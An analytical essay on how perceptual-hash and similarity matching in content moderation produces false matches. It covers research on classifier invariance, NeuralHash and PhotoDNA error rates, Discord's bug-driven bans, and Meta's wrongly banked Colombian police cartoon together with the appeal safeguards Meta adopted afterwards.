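People have no fixed standard for what counts as a copy, though the matcher in that calculation relied on one. Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) showed that judgements of likeness depend on what else is in view. Tversky asked people to sort Austria, Sweden, Hungary and Poland into two pairs, and 60% put Austria with Sweden. When another group had Norway in place of Poland, 96% put Austria with Hungary. In a separate test, people chose which of three drawn faces looked most like a fourth. Replacing one of the three reversed which of the other two people chose more often.

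Moderators' judgments of similarity probably also depend on what else is in the queue. A moderator might group the gunman's footage with a news report about it when the rest of the queue is cooking videos, but separate the two when the rest is news reports. The distance between two fingerprints depends only on those two items, so a fixed threshold can't account for this change in judgment.

Even a fixed standard leads to trouble, because resemblance isn't transitive. A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. Take a rule under which two captions match if they differ in at most one word:

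- Drinking bleach cures the virus
- Drinking bleach kills the virus
- Drinking bleach kills the patient

Each caption matches the next one, but the first and last differ in two words and don't match. They shouldn't match, because one is a dangerous falsehood and the other is a true warning.

In a longer chain of matching documents, the first and last can differ even more. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* gives the example of a paper under revision, where consecutive versions are roughly the same but version 100 is probably far from version 1. In a numerical example from Princeton University course notes, a hundred documents have the values 1, 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.99, and two documents match if their values differ by no more than a threshold of 0.01. Every document matches its neighbours, so a program that groups matching neighbours will put all hundred together,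 even though the first and last differ by 99 times the threshold.

Whether this does harm depends on what the operator does with a match. If the software compares every upload with the original reference item, only uploads within the threshold of that item get the label. But if it adds each match to the bank as a new reference item, the second caption gets the label because it resembles the false claim about bleach, and the warning then gets it because it resembles the second caption. The operator can prevent this by letting only moderators add reference items.

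Broder describes a similar choice for grouping documents. A program can compare each new document with a representative of the group, which may be the first member or something the program recomputes as the group grows. A fixed representative stops the drift, but it doesn't guarantee that the members resemble one another. For example, a 300-word article in which no three-word sequence repeats contains 298 such sequences. Its first 151 words contain 149 of them, and its last 151 words contain the other 149. Each excerpt therefore matches the article at a similarity threshold of 50%, the level Broder used to group over 30 million web documents. Yet the two excerpts have no three-word sequence in common, and one could contain an accusation while the other contains the reply.

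### Ignoring a crop and noticing a "not"

A matcher has to ignore large changes that don't matter and react to small ones that do. For years, most research on this conflict in image classifiers dealt with excessive sensitivity, where an attacker makes a change to a picture that people can't see and the classifier changes its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the opposite fault, where the picture changes completely and the classifier's answer stays the same.

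The researchers built a network that discards no information, so they could run it backwards to recover a picture from its final numbers. A thousand of those numbers are the network's scores for the thousand classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the rest do not affect its answer. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. Their network was about as accurate as others of its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% and 30.4% for two common ones. A related attack also worked on a conventional network.

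Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault partly to standard training, which rewards a network for right answers. If a few reliable cues are enough to get those answers, training doesn't push the network to use everything else that bears on the label. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the class from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to keep information about the class out of those numbers.

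*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why a distance threshold can't prevent both missed copies and false matches unless the distance is aligned with the correct labels. A distance is aligned if every item is closer to all items with the same label than to any item with a different one. Suppose instead that a cropped banner that keeps the original's false claim is at distance 12 from the original, while a version that denies the claim by adding "not" is at distance 4. A threshold of 3 misses the crop, a threshold of 12 catches both the crop and the denial, and any threshold from 4 to 11 catches the denial but misses the crop.

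Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a program that labels every item correctly, so it isn't a realistic solution. Given an aligned distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, you could label any new item correctly by finding the nearest example. The proof assumes that the item alone determines its label. If the label depends on consent or a licence, no distance between items is enough to determine it.

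Tramèr and colleagues tested the conflict on handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Other researchers had trained a network to withstand small changes, with a mathematical guarantee that for 87% of the test digits, no attacker could alter the network's answer by changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. The network's answer matched the human readers' answer on 12% of the digits edited by hand, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve, and on 60% of those edited automatically. The guarantee was sound, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would not change, even when the edit had made that answer wrong.

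In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) had already reported that networks hardened in this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to label-changing edits. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) looked for a training method that would help with both faults. The table shows how often their networks gave the right answer. The ordinary network scores zero on the harmless changes, which leave the correct label the same, because these are the changes an attacker could find that best fool the network.

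| Training | Unaltered digits | Harmless changes | Label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Hardened against harmless changes | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Hardened, then trained on label-changing edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Trained on both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once gives the best balance but is still a compromise. Another result bears directly on the carry-over premise. For the table, ten people labeled each edited training digit by judging what it now showed. When the researchers instead gave each edited digit the label of the image it was edited from, and trained the ordinary network on 500 of these, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

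The experiments used small networks and simple pictures, with only 100 test images for each kind of change, so the percentages are weak evidence about a bank of videos. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because digit recognition was the only vision task on which anyone had made networks strongly resistant to small changes. Learning the distance from data may ease the conflict. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) reports preliminary results in which this improved resistance to both kinds of attack. But the argument about thresholds applies to any distance that isn't aligned, including the ones that platforms use.

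### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two items that look nearly the same but deserve opposite labels. The 3 and the 5 that differ in 20 pixels are one example, and the banner about toilet paper and its denial are another.

Such pairs expose a fault that ordinary tests can hide. Suppose a test set has 10,000 posts with a false banner, of which 100 are rebuttals. A program that flags every post with the banner is right 99% of the time. On 100 contrast pairs, each with one post that spreads the claim and one that rebuts it, the same program gets one post right in every pair and scores 50%. If it earns credit only for getting both posts right, it scores zero. NevIR, the negation benchmark, scores search systems this stricter way, and some tests of AI monitors also use contrast pairs.

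Making a good pair of examples that look alike but deserve different labels takes work, because someone has to know which small change matters and other people have to confirm that it did. Tramèr and colleagues counted an edit to an image of a digit as successful only if more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new digit. At the looser of their two limits on changes in brightness, 88% of the edits made by hand passed, compared with 37% of the automated ones.

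In some pairs the two items are identical. A studio and a pirate upload the same file, or a woman and her former partner post the same picture. A program that receives only the file must give both uploads the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong no matter how its developers train it. If it also receives the licence or a record of consent, it may be able to tell them apart. Developers can therefore use these pairs to find out what information a system lacks. If the program fails on the file alone but passes once it can read the caption, it needed the caption, and a better fingerprint would not have helped.

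## When unrelated items match

A platform with a flawless matcher would still put a warning on the doctor's post that refutes a false banner. Real matchers also flag pictures unrelated to anything in the bank. A company can close someone's account or report her to the authorities because her photograph's fingerprint happens to match one in the bank.

Unrelated items sometimes match, but estimates of how often range from about one photograph in sixty to one in 50 billion. Part of the gap comes from testing different pictures, and much of the rest comes from dividing the number of matches by different totals.

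### Faces that share a fingerprint

Apple built NeuralHash to check photographs against known child sexual abuse material when customers uploaded them to iCloud. It presented the plan in 2021 and withdrew it after strong criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and Apple hasn't said what it does there. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026). They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the public CelebA collection and a second set of the same size with no people in it. They chose faces because abuse images often contain them and phones are full of them. They also made blurred versions, since abusers may blur faces to hide who they are.

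CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates, meaning pictures that look the same to a person, such as identical files, one photograph with two different filters, or the same person in a very close pose. A good fingerprint should match these and nothing else. The researchers counted a NeuralHash match only if all 96 bits agreed. PhotoDNA needs a threshold, and Microsoft doesn't publish the one it uses, so the researchers tried 150 and 175, the ends of a range recommended by earlier research.

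| Fingerprint and pictures | False matches | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either function, no people | 0 | not reported |
| NeuralHash, faces | 12 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, lightly blurred pictures | 12 | 65.9% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, moderately blurred pictures | 126 | 57.9% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred pictures | 270 | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
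| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The zero in the first row is good news, but it doesn't rule out false matches. The set contains about 20.5 billion pairs of pictures, and finding no false match among them is still compatible with a rate of one in 7 billion pairs. NeuralHash does sometimes produce false matches in general collections. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of different pictures in ImageNet with identical fingerprints, five years before Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel described the collisions they found as the first natural ones. Because ImageNet has over a million pictures, this is a far lower rate than the one for faces.

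Faces probably cause false matches for much the same reason as the small centred objects that pHash wrongly matched. They share a layout, with two eyes above a nose and mouth in the middle of the frame, and blurring removes much of the detail that distinguishes them. On the heavily blurred set, the first false match came after only about 3,100 pictures. Apple replaced the NeuralHash model around the end of 2023, but the new version produced 12 false matches on unblurred faces and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

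Both functions also missed many duplicates. The earlier research reported that PhotoDNA catches more than 99% of copies at thresholds between 150 and 175, but in this test it missed about a fifth. The two tests may have used different kinds of duplicates. If a woman turns her head slightly between two shots, the second is a new photograph, and a tool for finding copies could reasonably miss it. The NeuralHash figure also overstates what Apple's system would have missed, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical fingerprints as matches, while they note that Apple's documents allow for close ones. Accepting close ones would have produced more false matches.

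Loosening PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 found 294 more duplicates and added 31 false matches. That ratio becomes less favorable as the bank grows, because false matches increase while an uploaded copy usually still has only one original in the bank.

### Why 1,152 bits behave like 34

If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash were fair, independent coin tosses, you would expect to hash about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) pictures before two unrelated ones got the same hash. Among the unblurred faces, it took about 70,000.

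One reason is that some of the bits are lopsided. If bit i equals 1 in a share pᵢ of all pictures, and the bits are independent, the chance that two pictures agree on every bit is

P = (p₁² + (1 − p₁)²) × (p₂² + (1 − p₂)²) × … × (pₙ² + (1 − pₙ)²)

Two unrelated pictures have a 0.5 chance of agreeing on a fair bit, which equals 1 in half of all pictures. If a bit equals 1 in 80% of pictures, the chance rises to 0.68, and the bit separates pictures only about 0.56 times as well as a fair one. On pictures without people, every bit of NeuralHash equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

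Lopsided bits can't explain most of the loss. The researchers calculated that they would reduce the expected number of pictures from 281 trillion to about 12 trillion, still far above 70,000. The bits must also be correlated. If two bits always agree, the second adds no information, and in face pictures one feature often sets several bits.

PhotoDNA also loses bits because it accepts fingerprints that are close but not identical. Each 1,152-bit fingerprint encodes 144 numbers between 0 and 255. The researchers' program calculates the distance between two fingerprints by subtracting the numbers pair by pair, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If all 144 numbers differ by 12, the distance is 144, and the two pictures match at a threshold of 150. The closest false match in CelebA was also at a distance of 144. Earlier research had reported none below 200.

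Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarize these losses as an effective hash length, the number of fair, independent bits that would produce the same rate of false matches. Without the duplicates, CelebA has 197,970 pictures, which make about 19.6 billion pairs. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair. An ideal fingerprint of n bits matches one unrelated pair in 2ⁿ, and 2 to the power of 34.2 is about 19.6 billion, so PhotoDNA's effective length is 34.2 bits. At 175 it wrongly matched 32 pairs, or one in 612 million, which gives 29.2 bits. NeuralHash's effective length is about 31 bits, so on faces PhotoDNA at the looser threshold does slightly worse than NeuralHash, whose fingerprint is one-twelfth the size.

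A hash function's effective length depends on the threshold and the kind of picture. PhotoDNA made no false matches on the pictures without people, so its effective length is longer for them, but the test set is too small to show how much longer.

### A hundred million photographs

Suppose a bank holds 10 million pictures of faces like those in CelebA, and someone uploads an innocent portrait. The chance of a false match is roughly the size of the bank times the chance that two unrelated faces match. At a threshold of 150, one in 19.6 billion unrelated pairs matches, so the portrait has about a 0.05% chance of a false match. At 175, one in 612 million pairs matches, and the chance rises to about 1.6%. If people upload 100 million such portraits, the platform gets about 50,000 false matches at the stricter threshold and 1.6 million at the looser one.

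Ten million is a realistic size for a bank. The chat platform Discord reported in *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) that the American clearinghouse's database held more than 6.3 million hashes, and that databases around the world held more than 29 million. But those banks don't consist of celebrity portraits. If only a tenth of the 10 million entries were close-ups of faces, and those never matched the other entries, the totals would fall to 5,000 and 160,000.

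The estimate of 50,000 also rests on a single matching pair of pictures, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 1,300 to 280,000. The estimate of 1.6 million is much more reliable because it rests on 32 false matches. The researchers also checked their method at thresholds of 175 and 220, where its predictions came close to the number of false matches they observed.

CelebA is a narrow test in other ways. Most of the faces look straight at the camera, and over 70% of the people are white. The set contains no abuse material. The researchers asked organisations that hold such material for a way to test on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Real abuse images show bodies and rooms as well as faces, which should make them easier to tell apart from a family portrait, though heavily blurred ones could be harder. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept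 that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower, but argue that the official figures are too far from theirs for this to explain the whole difference.

### One in 50 billion of what?

The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on companies' voluntary searches for child sexual abuse, puts PhotoDNA's rate of false positives at no more than one in 50 billion, "on the basis of testing". The Commission's source is testimony that Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2019. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that the testimony doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. They also quote the requirements that Microsoft, Farid and the American clearinghouse drew up in 2008 for any such technology, which include an error rate of no more than one in 50 billion, so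 the figure was a design target before Farid presented it as an estimate.

If the 50 billion refers to comparisons between two pictures, the new results at a threshold of 150 don't contradict the figure. At one false match in 50 billion comparisons, you would expect 0.4 false matches among CelebA's 19.6 billion pairs, with about one chance in three of seeing at least one. The 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 would be far more than expected at that rate.

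A low error rate per comparison can still produce many false matches. Checking 100 million uploads against a bank of 10 million entries takes a quadrillion comparisons. At one error in 50 billion, that produces 20,000 false matches.

The 2008 requirement concerns how often the technology misclassifies "an image", which suggests that the figure of one in 50 billion is a rate per upload. If so, the estimate for faces at the stricter threshold, about one in 2,000, is about 25 million times higher than the requirement allows. No plausible correction for the test set would close that gap for portraits. PhotoDNA may still almost never err on pictures of other things, but nobody has published a test large enough to show it.

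### Thirty matches before anyone looks

Apple claimed that its system had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly identifying any given account. It planned to act only once an account had collected a certain number of matches, which its engineers have put at around 30. Apple could then have decrypted the matching pictures and had a person look at them before it reported anyone.

A rough calculation shows that requiring several matches is a powerful safeguard. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that an unblurred face has a 0.55% chance of a false match when NeuralHash compares it with 10 million others. At that rate, a customer who stores 1,000 portraits in a year should expect five or six false matches. If false matches occur independently, her chance of getting at least 30 is about one in four trillion, which is within Apple's claim even at this high error rate.

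With 2,000 portraits, however, the chance rises to about one in 650,000. Portraits also aren't independent of one another. A father who takes forty pictures of his daughter on the same swing gets forty similar fingerprints, so if one picture falsely matches a bank entry, the others are more likely to match it too. Apple's claim therefore depends on how many photographs people keep and how similar they are, as well as on the fingerprint. Apple never launched the plan, so there is no record of actual errors to test the claim against.

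The safeguard also lets some offenders through, since someone with 20 known abuse images would not reach a threshold of 30. It also works better for a company that scans whole photo libraries than for one that has to judge single uploads, such as a site where a man has posted one intimate picture of his former partner.

People can also create collisions deliberately, so even when an account has too many matches to be explained by chance, someone has to look at the matched pictures before concluding that the account holder had banned ones.

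### What companies find when they look

Companies that scan messages in the European Union report their errors to the Commission, and the error rates they report are far lower than the estimates for faces. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers private messages on Messenger and Instagram in 2024. The company acted on about 1.5 million pictures and videos that its matching technology identified as child sexual abuse material. Senders appealed over about 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800. It reports an overturn rate of 0.12%, which is the share of all the items it acted on.

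Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say this rate is in line with their own estimates for PhotoDNA, but the two percentages measure different things. Theirs is a share of innocent portraits, while Meta's is a share of the items it acted on. Meta would report 0.12% whether it had wrongly flagged 1,800 of a billion innocent pictures or 1,800 of a trillion, though its matcher's error rate would be a thousand times lower in the second case. Meta doesn't say how many items it scanned.

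The true error rate among the items it acted on is probably also higher than 0.12%. Senders appealed only about 5% of the actions, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded. If the unappealed actions were wrong equally often, there would be about 35,000 errors instead of 1,800. The real number is probably between the two, because appeals are as skewed a sample here as they were at Pinterest.

Google gives the European Commission a more useful figure, because it is based on reviewers' decisions rather than appeals. In 2024, Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items in the EU, and reviewers found that 10 of them (0.54%) were not abuse material. In 2023, they found 18 out of 1,576. These numbers are small, and some of the 28 items may have been true copies of material that a reviewer had wrongly added to the hash bank. Still, more than 98% of the flagged items were abuse material.

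Microsoft reported that it scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. If one item in 2,000 had falsely matched, as the stricter estimate for portraits implies, there would have been 4.8 million false matches, or about 185 for every item identified as abuse material. Microsoft may count only the matches that remained after review, so it could have rejected many others. But it would be strange if the company had reviewed so many false matches without mentioning them to the Commission.

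If Microsoft's matches were instead as accurate as Google's, it would have had about 140 false matches in 9.6 billion items, or roughly one in 70 million. This is a guess that combines two companies' figures, but it may be closer to the true rate for the ordinary mix of things people send than either one in 2,000 or one in 50 billion. PhotoDNA would still be a very good tool, but its error rate would be hundreds of times higher than the official one.

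The industry relies on matching because abuse material is far too rare for people to find by looking. Microsoft found fewer than three such items per million. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies, says that hash matching produces the vast majority of identifications and reports of abuse material.

### What a reviewer can fix

Human review works better against false matches than against most other errors in this field, because a reviewer can usually recognise a false match from the picture alone. A reviewer doesn't need a caption, a licence or a record of consent to see that a photograph of a chessboard isn't child abuse.

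The time needed to review false matches depends on the threshold. At half a minute each, the 50,000 from the example above take about 420 hours, and the 1.6 million take over 13,000. The European Commission describes a looser threshold as a choice companies make, using reviewers to filter out the additional errors.

It also harms users, because a stranger looks at private photographs that they did nothing wrong by sending. While users wait for the decision, they may lose access to their account and everything stored in it.

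Only some matches get a review. Meta has people audit daily samples of what its matching technology detects, and an alert sends large clusters of matches for review. A false match outside these samples and clusters stands unless the sender appeals, and the appeal may not reach a person. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who have wrongly lost their Facebook or Instagram accounts can often appeal only to more AI.

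### Chessboards on Discord

Discord, which has more than 200 million monthly users, said in 2023 that its staff reviewed any match other than an exact PhotoDNA match. The system it described combined PhotoDNA with a neural network that measures how similar two images are. In July 2026 users began to complain that Discord had banned them for posting chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories, which show a player's belongings in a grid. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

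In GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord explains that its systems compare uploads with known harmful material, and that "this kind of similarity matching can produce false positives". When the software flags something, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until staff have reviewed it. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. Reviewers looked at the pictures and cleared the users, but the same bug kept the bans in place. Discord counted about 8,200 such accounts between May and early July, and another 200 or so in a single weekend.

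Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked only the 200 bans from that weekend to "grid-like images" and said the others had involved other harmless pictures, though news reports tended to attribute all of the bans to grids. The company says it has unbanned everyone the bug affected, but users disputed this in a note they attached to the announcement, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

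The matcher wrongly matched harmless pictures to banned ones, which Discord had expected to happen occasionally. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that a software bug also turned temporary restrictions into bans and didn't restore the accounts that reviewers had cleared. Innocent users lost their accounts only because both faults occurred. Without the bug, about 8,400 people would just have been unable to upload pictures for a while.

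The faults also need different repairs. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of people banned, but anyone still falsely matched would have lost their account even if the reviewer saw the mistake. Repairing the enforcement code would have helped everyone who was falsely matched, without any change to the matching. Discord could have noticed the problem in May if it had been counting the accounts that stayed banned after its reviewers cleared them.

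The 8,400 bans are little help in estimating how often Discord's matcher errs, because the company hasn't said how many pictures it compared in those months. It also hasn't explained why grids triggered matches. Regular patterns may have similar fingerprints, as the striped pictures did under pHash. But the fact that 200 people were affected in one weekend, all with the same kind of picture, could also mean that a few entries in the bank were matching far more pictures than they should. If so, Discord could have used reviewers' decisions and users' appeals to find the entries it needed to check.

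## One wrong judgement copied many times

A reviewer who puts a harmless picture in a bank makes a label error, and the matcher then repeats it on every copy.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user there commented on someone else's post with a cartoon that imitated the crest of the National Police. In the cartoon, three officers with raised batons kick and beat a person who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The motto reads "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick".

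The comment had been up for 16 months when Meta removed it in January 2022 because its picture matched an entry in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks. Each bank is for a particular rule or part of a rule, and this one was for Meta's ban on praising or supporting criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to check old posts as well as new uploads, and it must have done so here. By then, three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it.

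According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, but this time under its rule against violence and incitement. The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the comment again, found that the cartoon broke neither rule, and restored the comment about a month after removing it.

The same entry had caused Meta to remove other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in the bank until the case reached the Board. The appeal that led to the Board's decision was presumably one of the five that failed. If it had succeeded, the user would have had no reason to go to the Board, and the entry might have stayed in the bank longer.

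Meta worked out how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The number of appeals allows only a very rough guess at the total. If users appealed 5% of the removals, as senders did when Meta acted on matches for child abuse material in the EU, Meta removed about 4,300 copies. If they appealed 0.22%, as Pinterest's users did over adult content, it removed nearly 100,000.

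### Two reviewers, an appeal and an alert

To prevent this kind of error, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had entered the cartoon by mistake, and the Board's decision doesn't explain how the mistake got past a second reviewer.

A second reviewer helps less when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5% of harmless pictures. If every picture is equally likely to mislead each of them, two reviewers will both be wrong 0.25% of the time. If instead 90% of the pictures mislead nobody and the other 10% each mislead half of all reviewers, one reviewer is still wrong 5% of the time, but two are both wrong 2.5% of the time, which is ten times as often. Requiring a third reviewer to agree only halves that, to 1.25%.

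The cartoon may well have been misleading, because a bloody crest with armed men on it could look like a gang's emblem to anyone who doesn't recognise the police crest or understand the motto. If so, one reviewer who knew Colombian politics would have been more useful than several who didn't.

The user's appeal failed, but it should still have exposed the mistake. When Meta changed its reason for the removal, it stopped relying on the claim that the cartoon supported a criminal organisation. But that claim was the only reason for the cartoon to be in that bank. A system that records only whether an appeal succeeded would not capture this change, so it would help to also record which rule the reviewer applied.

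The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, also raised the concern in its comments to the Board that moderators may be influenced by learning that a post matches something already logged as a violation. Meta confirmed that its banks can provide guidance to reviewers. Any such influence must have been weak in this case, because nearly all of the appeals succeeded.

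Meta also had an alert for entries that led to many successful appeals, and it notified an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't tell whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people responsible for judging the cartoon. Meta said some delay was normal but didn't say when it would have acted.

Without an alert, 215 appeals about one picture would be almost impossible to notice. Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* counts more than 7.3 million appeals on Facebook and Instagram in the first 28 days of February 2024. At that rate, 215 appeals arrive in about 70 seconds. Appeals about one picture stand out only if software groups them by the bank entry that caused the removals.

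### Few wrong entries, many wrong removals

Copying a wrong label many times increases the number of errors, but it doesn't necessarily increase the error rate, because the platform also copies the correct labels many times. What matters is whether people post the wrongly banked items more often than the others:

share of removals that are wrong = share of entries that are wrong × (average matches per wrong entry / average matches per entry)

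Suppose a bank has 10,000 entries, of which ten are wrong. If each entry matches 50 posts, the platform removes 500,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. The error rate is 0.1% for both entries and removals.

Now suppose one of the ten wrong entries is a popular cartoon and matches 100,000 uploads instead of 50. The platform removes 599,950 posts, 100,450 of them wrongly. The share of wrong entries is still 0.1%, but the share of wrong removals rises to 16.7%. Deleting that single entry would lower it to 0.09%.

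An auditor who checked a random sample of 500 entries from this bank would have a 5% chance of seeing the cartoon, and would most likely find no errors. A random sample of 500 removals would contain about 84 wrong ones, nearly all of them copies of the cartoon. It therefore makes sense to audit removals, or to start with the entries that match most often.

Large differences between entries do occur, as Pinterest's counts of removals per image showed.

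It is less clear whether wrong entries match more often than correct ones. People sharing a harmless political cartoon have no reason to disguise it, whereas those who post real propaganda may alter it to avoid detection or may lose their accounts. But supporters of an armed group may flood a platform with its videos, while a holiday photograph banked by mistake may never appear again. Meta hasn't published the data that would settle this.

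A fault in the matching software can have a similar effect without any wrong label. Meta reported that in the first quarter of 2022 it restored more than 413,000 items that its media-matching technology had flagged by mistake because of a bug. That figure counts flagged items, which could all have matched a handful of entries in the bank. The Center for Democracy & Technology seems to have read it as the number of entries when it asked how over 400,000 items had come to be in the bank.

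### Sending the correction back

A successful appeal normally corrects one removal. To correct the rest, the platform has to treat the appeal as evidence about the bank entry.

One way to do this is with Meta's "appeals circuit breaker". According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, this feature pauses enforcement on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals. Reviewers then judge the item again and can remove it from the bank.

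Suppose an operator pauses an entry after five successful appeals, if at least half of the appeals so far have succeeded. This rule would probably have paused the cartoon's entry after five or six appeals instead of leaving it active through 215. Supporters of a terrorist group couldn't disable a correct entry just by filing thousands of appeals, because reviewers would reject most of them. A correct entry could still be paused if many people had used the banked video lawfully, for instance in news reports, so a person has to find out why the appeals succeeded before deleting the entry.

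The number of wrong removals before the breaker trips depends on how often people appeal. If they appeal one removal in 20, it takes about 100 wrong removals to produce five successful appeals. At Pinterest's rate of about one in 450, it takes about 2,250. An entry that matches only 50 uploads will probably never trip the breaker at either rate. To find such entries, the platform has to recheck a sample of its entries from time to time.

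Users also need to know what they are appealing. The person who posted the Colombian cartoon told the Board they were confused about why Meta had removed it. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended that Meta tell users when a match has caused a removal and let them appeal both the removal of their post and the item's inclusion in the bank. It also wanted moderators to be able to challenge entries they think are wrong. An appeal adds little evidence if an AI system handles it and simply relies on the bank's label. Constantin reports that AI systems often handle appeals over banned accounts.

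Pausing or deleting an entry stops further removals but doesn't restore the posts already removed. To restore them, the platform must have kept the posts and a record of which entry caused each removal. It then has to withdraw the penalties. Meta gives accounts strikes for some violations and may limit what they can do, so a user who had posted the cartoon in several places could have received several strikes for one reviewer's mistake. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and reversed the resulting strikes and account limits.

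A penalty can remain in place after the judgement behind it is reversed, as happened when Discord's software kept accounts banned after reviewers had cleared them. Such errors are more serious when bans are permanent. In its first ruling on permanent bans, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a fair appeals process and more transparency, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

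A platform can also keep a bank of items it knows are permitted, which Meta calls an "ignore" bank. When reviewers find that an item doesn't break the rules, they can move it from the enforcement bank to an ignore bank, so that software leaves later copies alone. This protects the item if another moderator misjudges a new copy or a classifier flags one, and it saves reviewers from clearing the same item repeatedly.

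An ignore bank also carries labels from one item to similar ones, so it can spread mistakes too, by leaving harmful posts up. If someone alters the police cartoon by adding a small line of text that calls for a named officer's murder, the fingerprint may hardly change, and the software may leave the altered version up. If a reviewer wrongly puts a real recruitment video in an ignore bank, every copy gets the same protection. Such errors are harder to find through appeals, because no post was removed, so the platform would have to rely on reports from users who saw the video.

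### What Meta has done since 2022

The Oversight Board asked Meta to re-examine entries with high rates of successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish the rate of wrong entries for each policy.

In its 2023 reply, Meta agreed to parts of the first two requests. No single team ran all of its banks, so it planned to introduce changes gradually. For some established banks, staff were already pulling out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. More teams would adopt the circuit breaker, and some were working on a tool to tell whether errors came from the matching algorithm or a reviewer. Meta declined to set one deadline for every bank because the banks serve different purposes.

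By 2025, Meta had a system that detected when a banked item was increasingly matching posts that didn't break the rules. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) credits this system to the cartoon case and asks for a similar one for symbols, such as runes, that are used both by hate groups and by other people. The Board also complained that Meta didn't collect detailed enough data on how it enforced its rules about these symbols. Meta's reply, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), says that its existing system already covers symbols in its banks for dangerous organisations.

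Meta described a stronger rule in March 2026, in the appendix to its report on the Oversight Board for the second half of 2025. When its software detects a high volume of matches for a banked item, Meta now pauses enforcement on that item so reviewers can check it. If they don't finish within the target time, Meta suspends enforcement on it permanently.

Under this rule, the month of inaction in the cartoon case would have left copies of the cartoon up instead of removing them, if it had enough matches to trigger the pause. But a harmless cartoon that went viral and an attack video that supporters are reposting can both produce many matches. Pausing enforcement on the video would do the most harm in the hours when people were spreading it fastest. Successful appeals are better evidence that an entry is wrong, but they take longer to arrive.

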